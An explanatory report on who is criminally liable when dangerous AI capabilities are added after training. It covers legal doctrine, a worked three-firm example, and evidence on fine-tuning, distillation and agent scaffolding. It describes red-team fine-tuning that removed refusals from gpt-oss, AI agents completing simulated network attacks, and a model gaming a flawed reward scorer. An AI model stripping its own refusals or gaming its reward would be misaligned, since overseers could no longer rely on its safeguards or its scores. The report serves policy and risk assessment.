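# Who commits an AI training offence when dangerous capabilities are added after training

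## The offence, the three actors and a worked example

In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop an artificial intelligence (AI) system with certain dangerous capabilities. This is a capability-defined offence, meaning that guilt depends on what the system can do rather than on how it was made. But an AI model can gain abilities after its developer finishes training it. Someone else may train it further, connect it to tools and software, or let it compute for longer on each problem, and any of these steps may add an ability it lacked before.

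Several people can therefore contribute to one dangerous system. The original trainer produces the base model, which is the model as that firm leaves it. A modifier changes the weights of a model that someone else trained. A deployer runs the model, chooses the software around it and pays for the computing. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use a wider term, "downstream developer", for anyone who alters someone else's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. They include both individuals and large corporations, and expect the group to grow. They also note that the original trainer is unlikely to be able to predict every change that downstream developers will make, while downstream developers may know too little about the underlying model to recognise the risks of their changes. These gaps in knowledge matter a good deal for criminal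 guilt.

### How a model is made and used

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the trainer's software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and programming skill, though no engineer chose any individual weight. The trainer knows what text the model was trained on but has to test the model to find out what it learned.

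Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights. The simplest form repeats the pretraining procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as solved problems in one field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Original trainers usually do some fine-tuning before release, and engineers often use "base model" to mean the weights before that fine-tuning. For questions of liability, it is more useful to distinguish between the work of different firms, so the original trainer's own fine-tuning counts as part of making the base model.

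Scaffolding is ordinary software that runs around the model without changing its weights. It takes the model's output, runs it as a command on a computer, feeds back the result, and repeats until the task is finished. A scaffold may also store notes, search the web, or start many copies of the model and divide the work among them.

Inference is running the finished model. Each token takes some computation, and a deployer can improve performance by using more of it, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts at one problem, or many agents working in parallel.

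Who can take these later steps depends on how the original trainer releases the model. A firm that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off, but one that publishes the weights lets anyone download, modify and run the model, and has no practical way to recall the copies. Williams and colleagues expect modification to pose greater risks where the weights are public or the original model is highly capable.

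### Counting the computation

The unit for all of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. It measures an amount of work, not a speed. Two estimates are in common use:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The 2 is the number of operations per weight needed to process one token, because the computer multiplies each weight by some number and adds the product to a running total. Training includes that same pass and a second one, backwards through the model, to work out how each weight should change. The second pass takes about twice as many operations as the first, or about four per weight, which brings the total to 6.

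Both formulas are approximations, but they are accurate enough for a legal argument about factors of ten. They leave out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to one another. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the parameter count should include only the weights in use. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the training formula suggests, because the model must first generate the attempts it trains on.

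### Two ways to define the crime

A training-compute threshold is a legal line set at some number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act uses one to single out models for extra duties. A legislature could also make it a crime to train a model above a threshold without permission. Such a rule is attractive because it offers certainty. A firm can calculate the figure before training from the size of the model and the amount of data, an investigator can check it later against the data centre's records, and the figure for that run doesn't change once the run is over.

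A legislature concerned about danger cares about FLOP mainly as a proxy for what a system can do, and it can instead define the offence by capability directly. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the British proposal, defines the forbidden system by its power to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police, and treats compute only as a resource for the state to monitor. However, nobody can calculate a capability in advance. People have to test for it, and the result depends on how hard they try and what they attach to the model. Capability is also a property of the whole system at a particular moment, and the system's parts may come from different people or firms, whereas a FLOP count covers a single training run, usually by one firm.

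No country is known to have made training a dangerous model a general crime. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day Sobel was due to present the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it.

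The American proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, according to their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticised it for banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

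Tennessee came closer to enacting a training offence but did not do so. A state senator introduced a bill in December 2025 under which developers who trained models that engaged in certain conduct, such as encouraging suicide, would have committed a Class A felony, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026). The governor signed the bill in May 2026, but the legislative tracker FastDemocracy shows that legislators had by then reduced it to an instruction that a state body study AI and report by the end of January 2027.

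Parliament has enacted a narrow offence concerning one kind of AI tool. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes an offence of adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The word "adapting" fits a person who fine-tunes an innocent image model to produce such images. But the offence concerns a tool with one recognisable illegal use, so it offers limited guidance on a general-purpose model that has a dangerous ability alongside thousands of harmless ones.

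### The parts of a crime

Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American practitioners, starts from those two elements. The act is whatever the statute forbids, so much depends on the statute's verb. Reason lists developing, possessing, funding and deploying among the acts that the American bill would prohibit. Development ends at some point, but possession continues for as long as a person keeps the thing, which can change when a crime took place.

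In the American usage that Just Security describes, a person acts willfully if they know that what they are doing is unlawful. Acting knowingly requires less: the person must be aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, but need not know that it is illegal. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a defendant who deliberately avoids learning those facts may be treated as knowing them.

Recklessness, the taking of an unjustified risk, is lower on the scale, and the test for it varies. American courts usually ask whether the defendant consciously disregarded a known risk. ControlAI's draft would also cover a person who failed to give the risk due consideration, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have carried on.

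Even recklessness is hard to prove against the maker of a product. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after the fuel tank of a Pinto caught fire and three passengers died. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and accepted the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors brought no charges against the company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who investigators had found was distracted by a streaming device. Just Security concludes from these cases that a maker's liability depends on whether the specific harm was predictable and on how the maker responded to warnings. The Tempe case also shows how readily the last person in a chain is blamed, because that person's failing is often the easiest to prove.

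The act and the state of mind must also occur at the same time. If a firm finishes training a model in January and learns in June that it is dangerous, that knowledge cannot make the training a knowing crime. Prosecutors would need some later act, such as continuing to supply the model, or a legal duty that the firm neglected.

Some crimes require a result as well as an act. Homicide requires a death, while perjury is complete once the witness has lied on oath, whether or not anyone believes the lie. Where the definition includes a result, the prosecution must prove that the defendant caused it. Courts usually start by asking whether the result would have happened without the defendant's act, but that test alone would include too many people, such as the manufacturer of the chips used in training. Courts therefore treat some later events as breaking the chain of causation. The most important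 here is the intervening act, a later person's free and informed choice. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when another adult freely chose to inject it and died.

It is not obvious whether an offence defined by a capability includes a result. Under a statute against "developing a system that has capability X", a court might treat the capability as a circumstance, so the system must have it while the defendant is developing the system. Or the court might treat the capability as a result, which could appear months after the defendant stopped work. The parties would then argue about causation and intervening acts.

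A person can also be guilty through someone else's crime. The principal commits the forbidden act with the required state of mind, and an accessory helps or encourages the principal. Accessory liability generally requires that a crime be committed, so if the last person in the chain commits no offence, those who supplied that person usually cannot be guilty as accessories. The mental requirement also tends to be stricter for accessories than for principals. According to Just Security, American law requires an aider to take some affirmative step to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed. Knowing that a customer may misuse a service is not enough. English law similarly requires an intention to assist or encourage.

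Two American prosecutions help show where this line falls. Staff of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted others. The charge required proof of purpose similar to that required for aiding, though it was not formally an aiding charge. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as any other customer. The Department of Justice dropped that case four days into the trial. A firm that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to use looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

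Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, draws a comparable distinction for AI across legal systems. People who purposely design a system for crime, or use one that way, raise few new problems, and the provider of a platform built to enable offences may be an accomplice of its users. The hard cases are those in which everyone acted lawfully but their interaction caused harm. For these cases, Panattoni warns against creating broad new crimes whose real aim is to manage risk, but also against leaving gaps in which no one is held responsible for a serious harm.

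The actors in AI are mostly companies, and a company can be guilty only through people. English prosecutors traditionally had to show that the guilty individual was the firm's "directing mind and will", which is difficult in a large organisation. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has changed this, according to the law firm CMS (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*). Since 29 June 2026, an organisation has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation's activities, whatever their job title. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, adds that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable compliance procedures. American federal law is broader, since a company may be liable for the crimes of quite junior employees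 who act within their jobs and partly for its benefit. Under section 250, the prosecutor must still find one senior manager who committed the whole offence, and nothing in the section allows a court to combine the conduct of separate firms.

### Firms A, B and C

In this invented example, a country's law prohibits AI systems that can break into and take over well-defended computer networks with no person directing the steps. Three unconnected firms do the following.

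Firm A trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. Firm B downloads them, fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens and publishes its own version. Firm C takes B's version, adds scaffolding that gives it tools, memory and copies of itself, and runs 100 billion tokens of inference.

| Firm | Step | Calculation | FLOP | Share of A's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
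| A | Pretraining | 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion | 9×10^23 | 100% |
| B | Fine-tuning | 6 × 30 billion × 20 billion | 3.6×10^21 | 0.4% |
| C | Inference | 2 × 30 billion × 100 billion | 6×10^21 | 0.7% |
| All | | | 9.1×10^23 | 101% |

Only the combined system has the prohibited capability. A's model lacks it, and so does B's version when someone only asks it questions. C's scaffolding and spending would not have been enough with A's unmodified weights. The example leaves open what anyone at the three firms knew or foresaw, because the legal answer depends on it.

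If the country had instead set a threshold of 10^24 training FLOP, no firm would have crossed it. Even the firms' combined compute, with C's inference counted as training, would be about 9% below the threshold.

Under the capability-defined offence, a forbidden system plainly exists, but it is unclear who committed the offence and when, because each firm can point to facts in its defence. A did about 99% of the computing, but it finished before any system had the capability. B changed the weights at a tiny fraction of A's cost, and what it published could not do the forbidden thing unaided. The capability first appeared at C, which never trained anything.

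## How fine-tuning adds capability at a small fraction of the original cost

In the example, Firm B spends 0.4% of Firm A's compute on fine-tuning and produces a version that Firm C can turn into a prohibited system. Published results make that ratio plausible, as long as the original model is strong and either a program can check the new ability or a better model can demonstrate it.

### Gains measured in training compute

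Test scores are a poor unit for comparing improvements, since ten extra points may be trivial on one test and enormous on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted scores into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For an improvement made after training, such as fine-tuning, the gain is the training compute that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the improvement, divided by the compute used in the model's original training. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

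One example in the survey is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1% of the original training compute. It then beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

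A gain of 5 on hacking tasks would make Firm A's model equivalent, on those tasks, to one trained with 4.5×10^24 FLOP, well over a threshold of 10^24. The compute actually used would have risen by 0.4%.

Davidson and colleagues used other people's published scores rather than running their own experiments. Those scores often gave only a lower bound on the gain, and the researchers had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were also narrow, though a narrow gain is enough for a crime defined by one capability. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on tests of instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tests.

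### Supervised fine-tuning and adapters

In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies questions with worked answers and adjusts the weights by the same procedure as in pretraining. The same formula gives the cost, which is much lower because fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In one stage, DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and went through the set two or three times. Pretraining had used 14.8 trillion tokens, so this stage took less than 0.1% of the pretraining compute.

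Changing every weight needs a lot of memory, because the software must keep several extra numbers for each one. With a low-rank adapter, the modifier avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of new numbers alongside them. For example, a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights holds 25 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 consists of two thin grids, 5,000 by 16 and 16 by 5,000, which together hold 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. The software multiplies the thin grids to produce a full-sized grid of corrections, which it adds to the frozen weights. Compute falls by less than memory, because training still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole model. However, it no longer calculates a change for each frozen weight, so the 6 in the training formula drops to about 4.

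Adapters make it harder to say who made the modified model. A modifier can publish only the adapter, a small file that does nothing until someone combines it with the original weights. If Firm B did that, Firm C would be the first to assemble the complete modified model.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

For reinforcement learning the modifier needs problems and a way to check the answers, but no worked solutions. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each question 16 times. A program rewards each attempt, mainly for a correct final answer, and the software then calculates:

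advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

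DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without first training it on worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning creates such ability or makes an existing ability reliable. The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. The whole project, including the finished R1 model, took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000, excluding salaries and earlier experiments on smaller models.

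V3-Base uses 37 billion of its weights on each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. At 4×10^14 operations per second per chip, a realistic rate for well-run training, that is about 2.3 million chip-hours. By this rough estimate, the R1 project used about 6% as much chip time as the pretraining, far below the one-third share of compute at which EU guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model.

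Developers have since spent much more on this stage. The electronics company Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. By the same rough method, and at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining would have cost about $10 million, so the reinforcement learning cost about a quarter as much. Experiments on much smaller models suggest that this proportion is not excessive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning grew from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million.

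So reinforcement learning is not always cheap relative to pretraining. But Xiaomi was improving a general-purpose model, and only 4% of its training tasks concerned cybersecurity. A modifier who wanted only one skill could run a much smaller programme. Many firms that could not pay for the pretraining could afford even $2.6 million.

The method also depends on a reliable checker. When DeepSeek used a second model to score helpfulness, the rewards kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, but it cannot easily judge an essay. The capability in the example, breaking into a computer, is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can verify whether the attempt worked.

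### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes the worked answers. The modifier sends the teacher questions, usually discards the bad answers, and trains the weaker model, the student, on the rest. The modifier pays for the student's training and the teacher's inference, but not for the teacher's training.

DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from other companies on the 800,000 examples, most of which came from its own reasoning models. One of these models, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 72.6% on the AIME after distillation. The same base model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distillation took about 2×10^21 FLOP, a little over half of Firm B's budget in the example. Preparing the examples took about 5,000 chip-hours,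 which cost about $10,000.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples can raise a model's test scores. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each. They then removed badly formatted questions and those that existing models could answer, and chose a varied set of 1,000, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), cost a few tens of dollars. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME and from 49.0% to 56.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

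The AIME has only 30 problems, so the score there rose from 8 correct answers to 15. The rise from 84.0% to 92.6% on a test of 500 mathematics problems is better evidence that the effect was real. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites a second team, Ye and colleagues, who also got competitive results from a small distilled set. The price of a few tens of dollars leaves out the work of choosing the 1,000 examples. Simpler ways of choosing them, such as picking at random, cut the AIME score by about 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain.

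Xiaomi's 2026 experiment is closer to the example because it included cybersecurity. Its engineers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 77.4 billion tokens that their own MiMo models generated. One pass over that data takes about 4.2×10^21 FLOP, slightly more than Firm B uses. The engineers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate version for each field. For cybersecurity, they used about 1,000 tasks in which the model had to reproduce a known software vulnerability.

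| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini): reproducing vulnerabilities | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro: repairing software | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| AutomationBench: office workflows | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |

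The cybersecurity score rose eightfold, but Xiaomi wrote that test itself and drew its tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Reproducing a known flaw is much easier than taking over a defended network. The result shows that a modifier can teach a small model a specific kind of security work, but not that such a model could do what the example's law prohibits.

Distillation also involves the teacher model's developer, which has no counterpart among Firms A, B and C. Google did not take part in training s1, but its model generated all of the examples. Such a developer may not know that a customer is using its model's answers to train another model.

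### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

All of these projects set out to build useful models, but in 2025 OpenAI deliberately tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous before publishing its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but could spend a seven-figure sum on further training. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system.

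For biology, they trained the model to answer specialist questions and find errors in laboratory protocols while using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three leading open-weight models from Chinese companies.

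Fine-tuning substantially raised the model's biology scores on many tests, and the fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests, by one point, and performed about as well as o3 on average across four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

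Training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model completed a full attack on a simulated network without hints. On OpenAI's internal scale, "High" capability in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

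OpenAI was testing its own product, although its training methods were probably better than most attackers' would be. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that the software around the model was simple, and that they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. Leaving the rivals without fine-tuning probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. The poor cybersecurity result also comes from one model in 2025. On SEC Bench Pro, which involves reproducing complex vulnerabilities, Xiaomi's previous Pro model scored 17.7 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 66.3, though the gain came from other training as well as reinforcement learning.

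Experts now recommend this kind of test more widely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before a developer releases weights. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. A developer whose test finds nothing has learned only what one team could do with one budget, and someone who modifies the model later may do better.

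### Adding a skill and removing a refusal

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by teaching it something new or by stopping it from refusing dangerous requests. Original trainers teach models to refuse through their own fine-tuning, which generally doesn't remove the ability to carry out those requests.

In the gpt-oss study, the released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline. The model clearly had not learned all of that biology during fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browser. They also found that a version without refusals kept its performance on general tests. In cybersecurity, the scores hardly moved, partly because the original model had never refused and so had no hidden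 skill to uncover.

Whether fine-tuning adds a skill or only removes a refusal matters for guilt because it changes what each firm made. Suppose Firm A's model could already break into networks but refused to, and Firm B's fine-tuning removed the refusal. A prosecutor could argue that A had already built the prohibited system. A would reply that a system which reliably refuses does not have the capability in practice. A statute that refers only to a system "having" a capability leaves that argument open. If A's model lacked the skill, A has a much stronger defence, and B's training becomes the more natural candidate for the offence.

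It also affects what B can be expected to have known. A modifier who removes refusals because customers find them annoying may not know which dangerous skills the refusals were blocking. One who trains a model on thousands of intrusion exercises knows what skills the model is being taught, though the purpose may be innocent. Wallace and colleagues note that training for ordinary science or security work can produce harmful ability as a by-product.

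An expert witness could often separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of adding skill by testing three versions of the model: the original, the original without its refusals, and the modifier's version. Any gain from the first to the second comes from removing refusals, and most of any further gain in the third comes from added skill.

Third, the original trainer may have kept dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so the model never learned it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on models of proteins. Filtering reduced the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. According to the Institute, undoing filtering often takes much more compute than undoing safeguards added later. A modifier who adds a filtered skill is teaching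 it to the model for the first time, and an original trainer who filtered carefully can say that the weights it released lacked the skill.

### What the base model contributes

Cheap fine-tuning depends on expensive pretraining. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method began to work on models of 32 billion parameters and above. Size is not the only factor, since DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

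Fine-tuning can also improve some abilities much more than others. Reinforcement learning raised V3-Base's AIME score fivefold, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 87.1 to 88.8. Its score for following formatting instructions fell from 58.6 to 46.6. In the gpt-oss study, most of the remaining failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses: poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Training on 264 security exercises did not fix them.

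Because of this dependence, Firm B can argue that training on 20 billion tokens would have achieved nothing with a weaker model. Firm A can answer that thousands of other people downloaded the same weights and only B trained them towards the prohibited ability.

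## How scaffolding and inference-time compute add capability without any training

Firm C never changes the model's weights, but the prohibited capability first appears when the firm adds scaffolding and pays for a great many tokens. The scaffolding makes the extra tokens useful, because a model that can only answer one question at a time gains little from a budget of millions of tokens.

### The agent loop

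An agent scaffold works by repeating a short cycle:

1. The software sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command to run.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, money or tokens.

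Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model outputs a request for a file, and the software returns its contents. The model then writes a change, and the software applies it and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the software returns the error message and the model tries something else. Without this loop, the model would have to write the whole repair in one go, with no feedback on whether it worked.

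Tools determine which actions the model can take. A command line lets it run programs, and a browser lets it look up facts missing from its weights. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, access to a browser accounted for part of the improvement in biology.

Memory is necessary because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A common solution is compaction, in which the model summarizes the older parts of the record when it grows too long, and the software replaces those parts with the summary. The run can then continue well past the size of the window.

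A scaffold may run several copies of the model. One copy divides up the task, each of the others (the sub-agents) works on a part with its own fresh record, and the first copy combines their reports. A scaffold may also include a checker, which tests the work before the system accepts it. The checker may be a program, such as a set of software tests, or another model that acts as a judge.

### The same weights under different software

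To measure what the software contributes, researchers have to keep the weights fixed and change the software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Every model used the same simple loop and could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the software only acknowledged each answer, and in the other half it graded each one with perfect accuracy.

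The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the last useful one.

| Test | Type of task | Gain without grading | Gain with grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 8.4 | 12.4 |
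| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Grading helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that the models could not work through a list of options. The benefit was statistically clear only there and on SWE-Bench Pro, and the FrontierMath result comes from just 12 problems. The column without grading is generous because it counts a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even one the model later abandoned.

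A less careful comparison comes from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, in which AI agents try to match human records for training a small language model quickly. The model Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap to the human record under one agent program and 45.8% under another. The better run took 3.6 days and the other took 5.1. However, the two programs had almost equal results after the first day, and a six-point difference between single best results could easily be luck.

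These effects are modest for models that already had a working loop. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A deployer who builds software for one task may gain more.

### Longer work, repeated attempts and parallel agents

A deployer can use more inference compute by letting the model work for longer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can build on them, detect mistakes and change its approach. In an agent loop, more compute also lets the model take more actions and learn from more results.

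Another option is to run the same task many times and select the best attempt. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and more attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. The gain was only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Ten short runs did better than one long run from about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget because they made better use of a single long run.

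A deployer can also have many agents work on one task together. Unlike agents making separate attempts, these agents share what they find, so one can map a network while others examine particular machines. This saves time more reliably than it saves compute, because the agents have to read one another's reports.

Selecting among attempts only works if someone can tell good attempts from bad ones. The figures for ten runs count a question as solved if any run solved it, which assumes a perfect judge. A nearly perfect judge is available at very little cost for the programming and hacking tasks that suit reinforcement learning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects extra inference to help most on tasks like these, where the answer is objectively verifiable, and on tasks that take people a long time.

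Without a good way to check answers, more attempts produce more right answers but also more wrong ones, and there is no reliable way to tell them apart. When McFadyen and colleagues credited only a model's first or last answer in the ungraded runs, success rates fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. An imperfect judge may still be useful, since in a small pilot a language model choosing among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests.

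A check must also be safe to repeat. An attacker who fails against a real company may set off an alarm, but most of AISI's simulated networks have had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. Results from those networks therefore probably overstate how much repeated attempts would help against an actively defended company.

### Larger budgets in cybersecurity tests

The most detailed evidence on inference budgets comes from hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, including both the text the model reads and the text it writes. An agent rereads much of its record on every turn.

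Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so every further gain of the same size costs a deployer twice as much as the last. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit still cost about $10 on average, and none reached $60.

Earlier models had gained little from large budgets because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. According to AISI, that began to change with models released in November 2025. A model's ability to use a large budget therefore depends heavily on its weights, which Firm C did not produce.

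AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest of these tasks took 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more, when AISI described them two months earlier in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

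AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expected larger budgets to improve performance further.

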